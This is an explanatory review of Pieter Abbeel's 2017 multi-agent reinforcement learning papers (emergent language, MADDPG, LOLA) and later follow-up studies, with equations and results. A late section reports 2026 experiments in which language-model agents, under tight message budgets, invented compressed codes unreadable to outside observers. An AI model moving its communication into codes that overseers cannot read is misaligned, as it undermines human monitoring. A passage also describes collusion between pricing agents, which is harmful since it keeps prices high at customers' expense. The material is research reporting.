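# Pieter Abbeel's multi-agent research: MADDPG, LOLA and emergent communication

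## Four papers on agents that learn together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a world where other agents are learning too. An agent might be a simulated robot, a car in traffic or a player in a board game. Its best action depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. In 2017 Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who also worked at the AI laboratory OpenAI, co-wrote four papers on this subject. All four put fairly small learning systems into simulated worlds or simple games. They bear on the hard question of whether agents that learn side by side end up helping each other and, if they do, whether that is because someone built the helpfulness in.

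### The papers and Abbeel's part in them

The first paper, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018), came out in March 2017 and appeared at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Igor Mordatch of OpenAI led the work, which tested whether agents that need each other's help would invent a language with reusable words.

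*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., June 2017) proposed MADDPG, a training method meant to work whether agents cooperate, compete or do some of both. Ryan Lowe of McGill University and Yi Wu of Berkeley were equal first authors. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) at the end of that year.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced LOLA in September 2017 in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Under this learning rule, an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what another agent learns. The team wanted to know whether such a rule would lead selfish agents to cooperate. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford and Richard Chen of OpenAI were joint first authors, and the team presented the work in Stockholm in 2018 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents.

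*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, October 2017) introduced RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling ring for testing whether agents can learn how to adapt quickly to an opponent that changes between rounds. Maruan Al-Shedivat of Carnegie Mellon University and Trapit Bansal of the University of Massachusetts Amherst did the work as interns at OpenAI, and the paper appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations.

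Abbeel is second of two authors on the language paper, fifth of six on MADDPG and on LOLA, and last of six on RoboSumo. Machine learning papers usually list the senior people who advised a project at the end, so he was most likely a mentor. Mordatch is also an author on all four papers, and there is at least as strong a case for Mordatch as the single person behind the series.

Most of what Abbeel has said in public about this work is in three OpenAI blog posts from 2017, each signed by a whole team. In *Learning to communicate*, which lists Abbeel first, the team bet that real language understanding would come from agents that learn words together with their effects on the world, rather than from "spotting patterns in a huge corpus of text". In *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate*, Abbeel and the MADDPG team called worlds in which agents compete for resources "stepping stones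 on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their main reason was that the difficulty of such a world matches the agents' skill, because an agent's rivals improve as it does. The LOLA team made a more modest claim in *Learning to model other minds*, describing their algorithm as a small step towards agents that model other minds.

The bet on emergent language was a poor forecast of where capable systems would come from. They came mainly from training on text corpora, the approach Abbeel now works on. Abbeel joined Amazon in 2024, according to Fortune's *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (2025), and in December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its frontier model research team, which builds the company's base models. On 1 December 2026, the team released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work whose weights anyone can download (Amazon, 2026).

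### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it gets from observation to action. In these papers the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable parameters people write as $\theta$, and it gives each possible action a probability. The quantity to maximise is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

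$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.96, a reward ten steps away counts for about two thirds of its value, while at 0.5 it counts for almost nothing. Whether cooperation is possible will depend on $\gamma$.

How does the agent improve? One common answer is the policy gradient, an estimate of how to change the parameters so that expected reward rises. In its standard form it reads

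$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return that tends to follow that action. The first factor is the direction in which to push the parameters to make the action more likely. The second is how hard to push. Actions that went well become more common, and actions that went badly become rarer relative to them.

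The agent has to estimate $Q$. The simplest estimate is the return that followed the action on that occasion, which is correct on average but very noisy, since a good move may precede a run of bad luck. So researchers often train a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward of an action in a given situation, and the policy (the "actor") learns from those predictions. The predictions are steadier than raw reward, as OpenAI explained in the MADDPG post, and the agent needs the critic only in training.

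The language and MADDPG papers both model several agents in one world as a Markov game. The game has a set of states, each describing the whole situation; a set of actions for each agent; a rule that gives the probability of each next state once every agent has acted; and, for each agent, a private observation and its own reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. An agent may see very little of the state. In the language paper, each agent has a goal that the others cannot observe, which gives it something to communicate.

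### Why other learners make learning hard

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the problem with agents learning together. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the second player chooses heads 70% of the time. For the first player, heads is then worth $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$ points a round and tails is worth $-0.4$, so the first player learns to choose heads. But the second player is learning too, and it shifts towards tails because the first player now chooses heads. Once the second player chooses heads only 20% of the time, heads is worth $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ to the first player, so what the first player learned is now wrong even though the rules haven't changed.

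This is called non-stationarity, because to one learner the world keeps changing as the other agents learn. Standard methods assume that the same action in the same situation leads to the same spread of results, and many of them save old experience and train on it repeatedly. Lowe and colleagues point out that this breaks down as soon as another agent's policy changes, because the old records no longer match how the environment behaves. Waiting for enough fresh data doesn't help much either. Al-Shedivat and colleagues stress that an agent gets only a limited number of interactions before its surroundings change again.

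Foerster and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it improves its own reward while treating the other agents as fixed. Most multi-agent learning at the time was naive in this sense. The LOLA team wrote in their post that, for a state-of-the-art agent of 2017, there was no inherent difference between another learner and, say, a tree.

In matching pennies, if both players choose heads exactly half the time, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. OpenAI therefore overstates the problem in its MADDPG post when it claims that a multi-agent environment has no stable equilibrium. There are often one or many equilibria, but agents that each follow their own gradient may circle around an equilibrium or settle on a bad one.

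More agents also mean more noise. If ten agents each press one of two buttons at random, and the group scores only when everyone presses the left one, they will score about once in a thousand tries and learn nothing from the other tries. Lowe and colleagues show formally that in a simple game with $N$ agents and two actions per agent, the chance that an estimate from a single try points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$.

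How much this matters for cooperation depends on the agents' rewards. Rewards can be shared, as in the language paper, where every agent receives the sum of what all of them earn. No agent can then gain at another's expense, so the agents only have to coordinate who goes where and how to tell them. Rewards can be opposed, as in matching pennies or a wrestling match, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither has a reason to cooperate. They can also be mixed, so that the agents have some interests in common and some in conflict. In traffic, for example, all drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first.

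Conclusions from the shared-reward case shouldn't be carried over to the mixed one. Designers who give agents a shared reward have already decided that the agents should help each other, so the experiment can show only that the agents learned how. MADDPG can handle all of these cases because it gives each agent its own critic, but that doesn't mean it resolves the conflict within a mixed reward. The standard model of that conflict is the prisoner's dilemma.

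### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs are losses because the traditional story is about prison sentences. If the other player cooperates, defecting improves one's own result from −1 to 0. If the other defects, defecting improves it from −3 to −2. Defecting is better either way, so in a single round it is the only rational choice for a player who cares only about its own payoff, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players then get −2, when they could each have had −1 by cooperating.

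Repetition changes this because a player's choice in one round can affect what the other player does in later rounds. The best-known strategy that uses this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous.

Against tit-for-tat, in a game with no fixed end and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.96$ (the value in the LOLA experiments), a player who always cooperates loses 1 point a round, for a discounted total of $-1/(1-\gamma) = -25$. A player who always defects scores 0 in the first round and loses 2 points in every later one, for a total of $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma) = -48$. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, scores 0 and −3 in turn, for a total of about −37. Cooperation is therefore the best reply, and two tit-for-tat players are in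 equilibrium.

By the same sums, the argument fails once $\gamma$ drops below one half. Both kinds of defection then beat cooperation, because the punishment comes too late to count for much. The argument also fails, at least in theory, if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Tit-for-tat is also a bit fragile. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages −1.5 per round until another accident ends it.

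Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including one in which both players always defect, because a player who cooperates against a constant defector gets −3 instead of −2. Which equilibrium two learning agents reach depends on how they learn, and Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners who start from random policies very probably end up defecting. LOLA is an attempt to change this outcome by changing the learning rule rather than the payoffs.

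### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the current name for research on how AI systems can help agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. The 2017 papers predate the name. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued for a field of that name. They wanted researchers to build agents with the abilities that cooperation requires, and tools that help whole populations, including people, cooperate. The abilities they listed include understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments. An invented language belongs under communication, and a rule that anticipates another agent's learning could count as a crude form of understanding.

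Five years later, the emphasis had shifted towards risk. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the failures of groups of advanced agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, and they correspond roughly to the shared and mixed rewards described above. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that can harm others. For example, if two shops' pricing programs play tit-for-tat, each keeping its prices high as long as the other does, the shops escape their own prisoner's dilemma but their customers pay more.

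## Observed behaviour: the language that simulated agents invented

The agents in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment invented a language with reusable words. It is less clear how much of its structure came from the agents' need for each other's help and how much came from the experimenters.

### The particle world

The agents are coloured particles that move around a two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. The MADDPG team reused this world. At every time step an agent can move, direct its gaze to a point, and either broadcast one of 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent. The symbols mean nothing at the start of training.

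Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should carry it out. The third part makes communication necessary. The red agent's goal may be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, but the blue agent cannot observe that goal. In the main experiments the agents cannot see each other either, so the red agent cannot reveal the goal by moving.

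The agents cannot simply send coordinates, because messages consist of symbols rather than numbers and each agent sees the world from its own position, turned by its own random angle. A landmark that is straight ahead for one agent may be to the left for another. According to OpenAI's post on the work, agents that shared one frame of reference had invented words for the "top-most" and "left-most" landmarks. Once the team gave each agent its own frame, the agents referred to landmarks by colour.

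All the agents use the same neural network, with the same parameters, but each has its own observations, goal and memory.

### Training through the simulation

Mordatch and Abbeel built a simulation in which every step is differentiable, including collisions, which they smoothed. They did this because the usual trial-and-error estimate of the policy gradient is very noisy when a message raises the reward only several steps later, and only if the listener reacts well. The program runs 1,024 random worlds forward, then uses backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, to work backwards from the total reward through every movement and message and calculate how the reward would change with each parameter. If the blue agent went to the wrong landmark, the calculation shows both how it should have reacted to the message and how the red agent should have changed the message.

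Discrete symbols get in the way of this. A slight change in the speaker's probabilities usually leaves the chosen symbol as it was, so the gradient is zero. The team's solution was the Gumbel-Softmax method, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, had just published. It starts from a known trick for drawing symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$: add a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each $\log p_i$, and pick the symbol with the largest total. Jang and colleagues replaced "pick the largest" with a smooth version:

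$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

If three symbols have totals of 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the listener receives a blend of 67% of the first symbol, 24% of the second and 9% of the third. At a temperature of 0.1, it receives almost only the first symbol. At both temperatures the shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient can pass from listener to speaker. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. Mordatch and Abbeel kept the temperature at 1 throughout training and used unblended symbols only in testing.

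### Rewards for common words and clear goals

The need to cooperate was not enough to produce the language the team had in mind. In OpenAI's words, the agents "frequently invented languages that didn't display the compositional traits we wanted". Some repeated one symbol with pauses in between, like Morse code. The team stopped this with a small charge for each utterance and a preference for finishing quickly. Others used a single symbol for a whole command, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". To discourage that, the team added a vocabulary reward. Each time an agent utters symbol $c_k$, the group receives $\log p(c_k)$, where

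$$p(c_k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of times agents have uttered that symbol, $n$ is the total for all symbols, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how readily new words appear. Mordatch and Abbeel give no value for $\alpha$. Setting it to 1 simplifies the fraction to the symbol's share of all utterances.

If agents refer to one landmark ten times, using symbol A for half and symbol B for the other half, the reward for each utterance is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, or −6.9 in total. If they use A all ten times, the total is 0. If they use A nine times and B once, the reward is −0.11 for each A and −2.3 for the B, so agents have a strong incentive to drop B. On its own, this reward would be highest if agents used one word for everything, but then no listener could tell the landmarks apart and the agents would fail at their tasks.

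The formula does not always favour sentences over one-word commands. With two actions and three landmarks, there are six possible commands. If the agents have a separate word for each and use them equally often, the penalty for a command is $-\log(1/6) = 1.8$. If they combine an action word with a landmark word, each action word makes up a quarter of all utterances and each landmark word a sixth, so the penalty is $1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2$, higher than for an established one-word code. Sentences have the lower penalty only when their words are already common and the one-word alternative is new, since a new symbol used once in a thousand utterances has a penalty of 6.9.

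This is probably why the variety of tasks mattered. Mordatch and Abbeel trained the agents on simple and complicated worlds at the same time. In a simple world, where context makes most things clear, the agents need only a word for, say, a colour. They can reuse that word in more complicated worlds, and the vocabulary reward favours reusing words over inventing new ones.

Agents are also rewarded for guessing one another's goals. Each agent's network outputs a guess for every other agent, and at the end of an episode the group's reward falls by the squared error of these guesses. The agents don't use the guesses to choose actions, but the reward means that an agent gains by making its goal clear even when no other agent acts on the information.

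### What the agents did

With communication, the agents' average reward on the physical tasks was −0.332 in training and −0.392 in testing. Agents trained without a communication channel got −0.919 and −0.920. These agents could not tell which landmark was meant, so their best strategy was to head for the middle of all of them. The switch from blended symbols in training to real ones in testing reduced the communicating agents' advantage by about a tenth.

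In worlds with two agents, the agents developed a separate symbol for each action and each landmark colour. The speaker typically uttered the symbol for "go to" first. The listener then moved towards the middle of the landmarks and turned to the correct one when it received the symbol for the colour. In worlds with three agents, they also developed symbols for the agents, distinct from those for the landmark colours.

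One of the paper's examples has a red, a green and a blue agent. The red agent utters three symbols, one per time step, which Mordatch and Abbeel label GOTO, RED and BLUE-AGENT, meaning that the blue agent should go to the red landmark. Over the same three steps, the blue agent utters RED-AGENT, GREEN and LOOKAT, meaning that the red agent should look at the green landmark. The green agent stays silent, presumably because its goal concerns only itself. The red agent puts the action first and the blue agent puts it last, consistent with Mordatch and Abbeel's finding that the three-agent language has no fixed word order. The "action first" pattern therefore belongs to the simpler language.

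The agents also coped with some situations they had not met in training. They ignored landmarks in unfamiliar colours. When two landmarks had the colour the speaker named, the listener went to the point between them. An agent given two conflicting instructions roughly averaged the two.

In another set of experiments, Mordatch and Abbeel turned off the symbols and let the agents see each other. An agent would look at a landmark, and its partner would go there. When the partner couldn't see where the agent was looking, the agent walked to the landmark and the partner followed. When the partner could neither see nor hear, the agent pushed it to the target.

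### How much the designers built in

The agents shared one reward, so their willingness to help was built in, and none could gain by sending a false message or withholding one. They also shared one set of parameters, and training corrected the speaker using the listener's mistakes. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 DeepMind paper, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues object that differentiable channels like this one effectively turn several agents into a single entity.

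Agents that learn separately find it much harder to start communicating, even with a shared reward. Bachrach and colleagues explain that if the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them, neither has much reason to change. They often saw agents fail to use the channel at all, and helped them by adding rewards for sending varied messages and for reacting to them. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, found that even those rewards left agents close to random guessing in a game where each had to tell the other what was in a picture. They instead had each agent learn to compress what it sees into a short code, from which it can reconstruct the picture's main features, and broadcast that code, so that messages carry information about the world before any agent has learned to interpret them.

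The penalty per utterance, the separate frames of reference, the vocabulary reward and the mix of tasks also encouraged compositional structure. Mordatch and Abbeel acknowledge this and include the vocabulary reward in their explanation. The evidence that the language was compositional is weaker. They assigned the English labels by hand after looking at when agents used each symbol, and they gave no numerical measure of compositionality. They also did not report the most direct test, which is to withhold some word combinations during training and see whether agents understand them later.

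### When reusable words fail to appear

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) ran that kind of test a few months later in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each property has four possible values, so there are 64 objects. The other agent has to find out two of the properties by asking. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and both win if the asker names both properties correctly. The team trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

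The agents solved the training objects perfectly in every version, but their languages differed:

| Symbols for asking / answering | Answerer's memory | Correct on new objects | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Kept | 25.6% | A code for each whole object |
| 3 / 12 | Kept | 38.5% | Symbols change meaning between rounds and tasks |
| 3 / 4 | Wiped after each round | 74.4% | One symbol per property or value |

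The middle row is surprising because the agents found a code that worked just as well in training as using one symbol for each of the three properties and twelve values. Each answer kept a stable meaning for a given question only when the answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart. Kottur and colleagues concluded that compositional language does not arise without an explicit need for it. This fits Mordatch and Abbeel's earlier experiment better than the paper's title suggests, since the vocabulary reward created such a need. The teams did use different methods, however. Mordatch and Abbeel had also tried a smaller hard limit on vocabulary, but their agents got stuck using one word for several concepts.

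In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) asked whether network size also matters. They start from a trade-off: composition saves memory but makes messages longer, much as in the calculation for the vocabulary reward. With five shapes and five colours, an agent that has a separate signal for each combination needs 5 bits per message but must remember 25 signals. An agent that names shape and colour separately needs 6 bits but only 10 signals.

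The team trained speaker and listener networks on a million possible objects, each with six properties of ten values, and varied the message length and network size. They then calculated each language's residual entropy, which assigns part of the message to each property and measures how much uncertainty about the property remains given that part. It runs from 0 for a fully compositional language to 1 for one with no such structure.

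When messages had 24 bits, enough for four bits per property, networks across the range of sizes could reach a score of 0. Resnick and colleagues had also expected networks above some size to memorise objects instead. One network with 971,400 parameters did memorise them, scoring 100% on the training objects and 0% on new combinations. Most networks did not, even at about 1.5 million parameters, so the team did not find the upper limit it was looking for.

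### Is anyone listening?

A symbol can match a situation perfectly and still have no effect on the listener. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), by Ryan Lowe of the MADDPG team, Foerster and colleagues, distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the speaker observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the listener does.

Researchers had pairs of agents play simple games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, but in at least 89% of games, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver. The link between symbol and action was about as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games). The link was a by-product of the network's design, because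 the same internal layers produced both the action and the symbol, and it almost vanished when the researchers used separate networks.

Mordatch and Abbeel's network also produces actions and symbols from shared layers, so the warning applies to their hand-made labels, but it doesn't invalidate their main result. Lowe and colleagues accept a rise in reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents are communicating, and Mordatch and Abbeel report a large rise, from −0.920 to −0.392. Their paper lacks a test of single words, such as swapping RED for GREEN in mid-message to see whether the listener changes course.

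### Language models that invent codes

Recent experiments instead use agents that already know human language. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model gpt-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a signalling game. In each round, the sender sees which of four objects, from a set of eight, is the target and sends a short string of letters, and the receiver guesses the target. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The models' parameters stay fixed, so the agents can learn only from the record of recent rounds and, in some versions, from a private notebook.

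With 25 possible messages and a notebook, the agents reached 86.7% accuracy in the last 50 rounds. With only eight messages, exactly one per object, they averaged 54.2%, because after an early mix-up they had no spare messages for repairing the code. The agents could succeed without building messages from reusable parts. The team measured topographic similarity, which is near 1 if similar objects get similar messages and near 0 if there is no relation. The most accurate of these agents scored 0.10, and most codes were lookup tables. The samples are small (three runs for the 86.7% figure and eight for the 54.2% figure), and the prompts told the agents to develop consistent codes.

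Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, gave language models a harder task. One agent observes a sick alien and can treat it, while the other has the treatment manual. The agents can write to each other in English, but every character uses up time. The team ran 120 trials of 15 rounds each with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. They varied the character budget (2,000 or 150) and whether the agents could discuss the code between rounds.

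On the generous budget, the agents used English and succeeded 92.1% of the time. On the tight budget, agents that could confer moved away from English. The team tracked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model of English predicts a text. It averaged 1,700 for these agents, against 320 for agents that had the generous budget and no discussion. In one run, "@L12gA" stood for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. Such codes helped, although most attempts on the tight budget still failed. Many codes had reusable parts, and agents could produce and understand some combinations they had never used before, which is the kind of evidence the 2017 experiment lacked.

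As in the particle world, the agents shared a goal and were penalised for communicating. Nothing rewarded them for hiding their meaning, but their messages still became unreadable to outsiders. Llama-3.3-70B never developed a code, but when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of a Sonnet team with it, it partly learned the team's language from watching earlier rounds.

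## Controlled comparisons: MADDPG and the adapting wrestlers

Unlike the language experiment, MADDPG doesn't need a differentiable simulation or one network shared by all the agents. Lowe and colleagues wanted a method that would learn from ordinary trial and error and work for agents with different or even opposed rewards. They compared it with methods designed for a single learner, using the same particle world.

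### How extra agents weaken the gradient

The earlier game with ten agents and two buttons illustrates the problem with the gradient. In its general form, each of $N$ agents chooses action 1 (the left button) with probability $\theta_i$ and action 0 otherwise, and the group earns a reward of 1 only if every agent chooses action 1. The expected reward is $\theta_1\theta_2\cdots\theta_N$, so every agent should raise its own $\theta_i$.

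Suppose each $\theta_i$ starts at 0.5. After one try, an agent's policy gradient estimate is the reward times the slope of the log-probability of its action. This is $1 \times 1/0.5 = 2$ if every agent chose action 1, and 0 otherwise because there was no reward. The estimate from one try points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is 1 in 4 for two agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

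Lowe and colleagues describe the general problem as variance that grows with the number of agents, though they acknowledge in an appendix that the variance falls in this game. The problem here is that the average estimate falls faster, so its ratio to the standard deviation drops from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

The proposition as printed mistakenly rewards the agents for any agreement, including everyone choosing action 0. With all the probabilities at 0.5, an agent that raises its $\theta_i$ gains as much from agreement on action 1 as it loses from agreement on action 0, so the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction. The proof uses the version given here, which rewards only agreement on action 1.

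### One critic per agent

MADDPG extends DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a single-agent method for continuous actions, such as pushing with a chosen force. A DDPG actor outputs one action instead of probabilities for different actions. A critic estimates the return for any action, and training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises that estimate.

In MADDPG each agent $i$ has its own critic, $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The input $\mathbf{x}$ is, in the simplest case, the observations of all the agents, and $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are all their actions. The actor, $\mu_i(o_i)$, receives only the agent's own observation. While the agents act, with some random noise added so that they try new things, a buffer stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards. The program regularly draws a batch of these records and moves each critic's prediction towards a target:

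$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$$

This is the reward that agent $i$ received plus the discounted value of the next situation ($\mathbf{x}'$), on the assumption that every agent then follows its policy. $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are slow-moving copies of the networks. At each update they shift 1% of the way towards the current versions, which keeps the target from jumping about. The program then improves the actor with this gradient:

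$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

The first factor is how to change the actor's parameters to alter agent $i$'s action slightly. The second is how the agent's predicted return would change if it altered its action this way while the others kept theirs. In this arrangement, which researchers call centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents use shared information while they learn and only their own observations when they act.

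Matching pennies shows why it helps to know all the actions. Heads was worth +0.4 to the first player at one stage of the opponent's learning and −0.6 at a later stage, but heads against heads is always worth +1, so a critic that takes both actions as input can keep learning from old records. In general, the next state depends only on the present state and the actions, whichever policies chose them. Knowing all the actions therefore makes the rules of the world stationary, but the value of a situation still depends on what the others will do later, so the target needs their policies.

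If those policies are unknown, each agent can train extra networks to predict the others' actions, but these networks still need the others' observations as input. In a simple communication task, this worked as well as using the true policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate.

Agents can learn to beat one rival and then fail when that rival changes. To address this, Lowe and colleagues also gave each agent an ensemble of two or three policies and picked one at random for each episode, so every agent faced some variety in the others' behaviour. In a task where an adversary tries to find and occupy a target, an adversary with an ensemble held the target for 5.55 time steps on average, compared with 4.25 for one with a single policy. In another task the gain was small (8.35 against 7.94).

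### How MADDPG compared with DDPG

In cooperative communication, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. In physical deception, a team knows the target and an adversary does not, so the team should spread out over all the landmarks to avoid revealing it. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob one of two messages using a key they share, while Eve tries to read it. In cooperative navigation, agents have to cover all the landmarks without bumping into each other. In each row below, every agent was trained with the same method.

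| Task | Measure | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | Listener reaches target | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Deception, 2 landmarks | Team / adversary reaches target | 94.4% / 39.2% | 74.7% / 38.6% |
| Deception, 4 landmarks | Team / adversary reaches target | 81.5% / 28.3% | 18.4% / 35.8% |
| Covert communication | Bob / Eve reads message | 96.5% / 52.1% | 92.7% / 67.6% |
| Navigation, 3 agents | Collisions; average distance | 0.209; 1.767 | 0.375; 1.858 |
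| Navigation, 6 agents | Collisions; average distance | 1.366; 3.345 | 1.585; 3.350 |

The communication result is the most convincing. The speaker only has to name the colour it observes, yet four other single-agent methods did even worse than DDPG. With DDPG, the speaker repeated one symbol and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks, much like the agents without a channel in the language experiment. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the learning signal is inconsistent, because the speaker loses reward for a correct message when the listener goes the wrong way. A critic that also receives the listener's action can distinguish a wrong message from a wrong move by the listener.

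With two landmarks, the 94.4% figure is how often the team reached the target, not how often it deceived the adversary. The adversary reached the target about equally often under MADDPG and DDPG. Matches between the two methods are better evidence of deception. An adversary trained with DDPG reached the target in 16.4% of episodes against a MADDPG team, while an adversary trained with MADDPG reached it in 59.0% against a DDPG team.

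In navigation, MADDPG's advantage shrank as the number of agents grew. It had 44% fewer collisions with three agents but only 14% fewer with six, and the distances with six agents were nearly equal. If the central critic helped mainly by offsetting the weakening gradient, we would expect the advantage to grow with more agents. The critic may itself become harder to train, since its input grows with every agent.

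The results for predators chasing a faster prey are mixed. When the prey was 30% faster, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey only 10.3 times. But DDPG predators caught DDPG prey just 9.4 times, so MADDPG prey were no better than DDPG prey at escaping them. When the prey was twice as fast, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 against 0.202). The team trained with only three random seeds for navigation and predator-prey, compared with ten for communication, deception and covert communication. It also reports these scores without error margins, so I would not read much into the small differences.

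The "mixed" environments in the paper's title are contests between teams, in which any two agents are either teammates with the same reward or opponents. None of the tasks is a prisoner's dilemma, and there is no reason to expect MADDPG to produce cooperation in one. Information about the other agent makes the central critic more accurate, but each agent still learns to maximize its own reward. An accurate critic would assign a higher value to defection, and the actor would learn to defect.

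### What became of the method

Amato (2026) writes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that MADDPG "is no longer widely used" because newer methods often perform better, but that many researchers have adopted its central critic. Foerster and a different group of co-authors proposed a central critic at about the same time, in a method called COMA, so credit for the idea belongs to both methods. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, call centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant paradigm in the field.

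MADDPG's most popular successor is MAPPO, which combines a central critic with PPO, a single-agent method that limits how far one update can change a policy. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) compared both MADDPG and MAPPO with naive learners, which they call independent. In the video game Pong, where each player can observe everything, the independent method DQN won more than half its games, while MADDPG and MAPPO did not. In a game where two agents each know only the other's target, independent learners did worse than the multi-agent methods, but giving DQN a memory closed the gap.

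The third comparison was on predator-prey, one of MADDPG's own test worlds. MADDPG behaved much like independent DQN, and its predators scored only slightly higher. MAPPO's predators scored far higher, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the predators had learned to cooperate. They probably had, but each method also trained its own prey, so a high predator score can also mean that the prey was bad at escaping. The team used default settings for every method, which may have suited some better than others.

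According to Amato, the central critic itself contributes less than the 2017 results suggest. An independent version of PPO, in which each agent's advantage estimate uses only local information, typically does about as well as MAPPO on the standard benchmarks. In theory, central and local critics lead to the same policy updates on average, under mild assumptions.

Local and central critics make different errors. Suppose two agents score 1 point if both press the left button, and the partner presses it half the time. A local critic values pressing left at 0.5. A central critic values it at 1 when the partner also presses left and at 0 when the partner doesn't, so the agent's updates vary with what the partner happens to do. If the partner starts pressing left 90% of the time, the local critic's value is out of date, while the central critic's two values are still correct. A central critic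 therefore stays more accurate when the partner's behavior changes, but it makes the actor's updates noisier. Lowe and colleagues had argued that a central critic reduces noise, which is true compared with learning directly from rewards but not necessarily compared with a well-trained local critic.

Amato also identifies a mistake that MADDPG and COMA helped spread, giving the critic the true state of the world instead of what the agents have observed. In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agents can either open a door or listen for an unreliable clue. If the critic is given the tiger's true position, listening doesn't increase the value it predicts, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first. The remedy is to give the critic the agents' histories as well as the true state.

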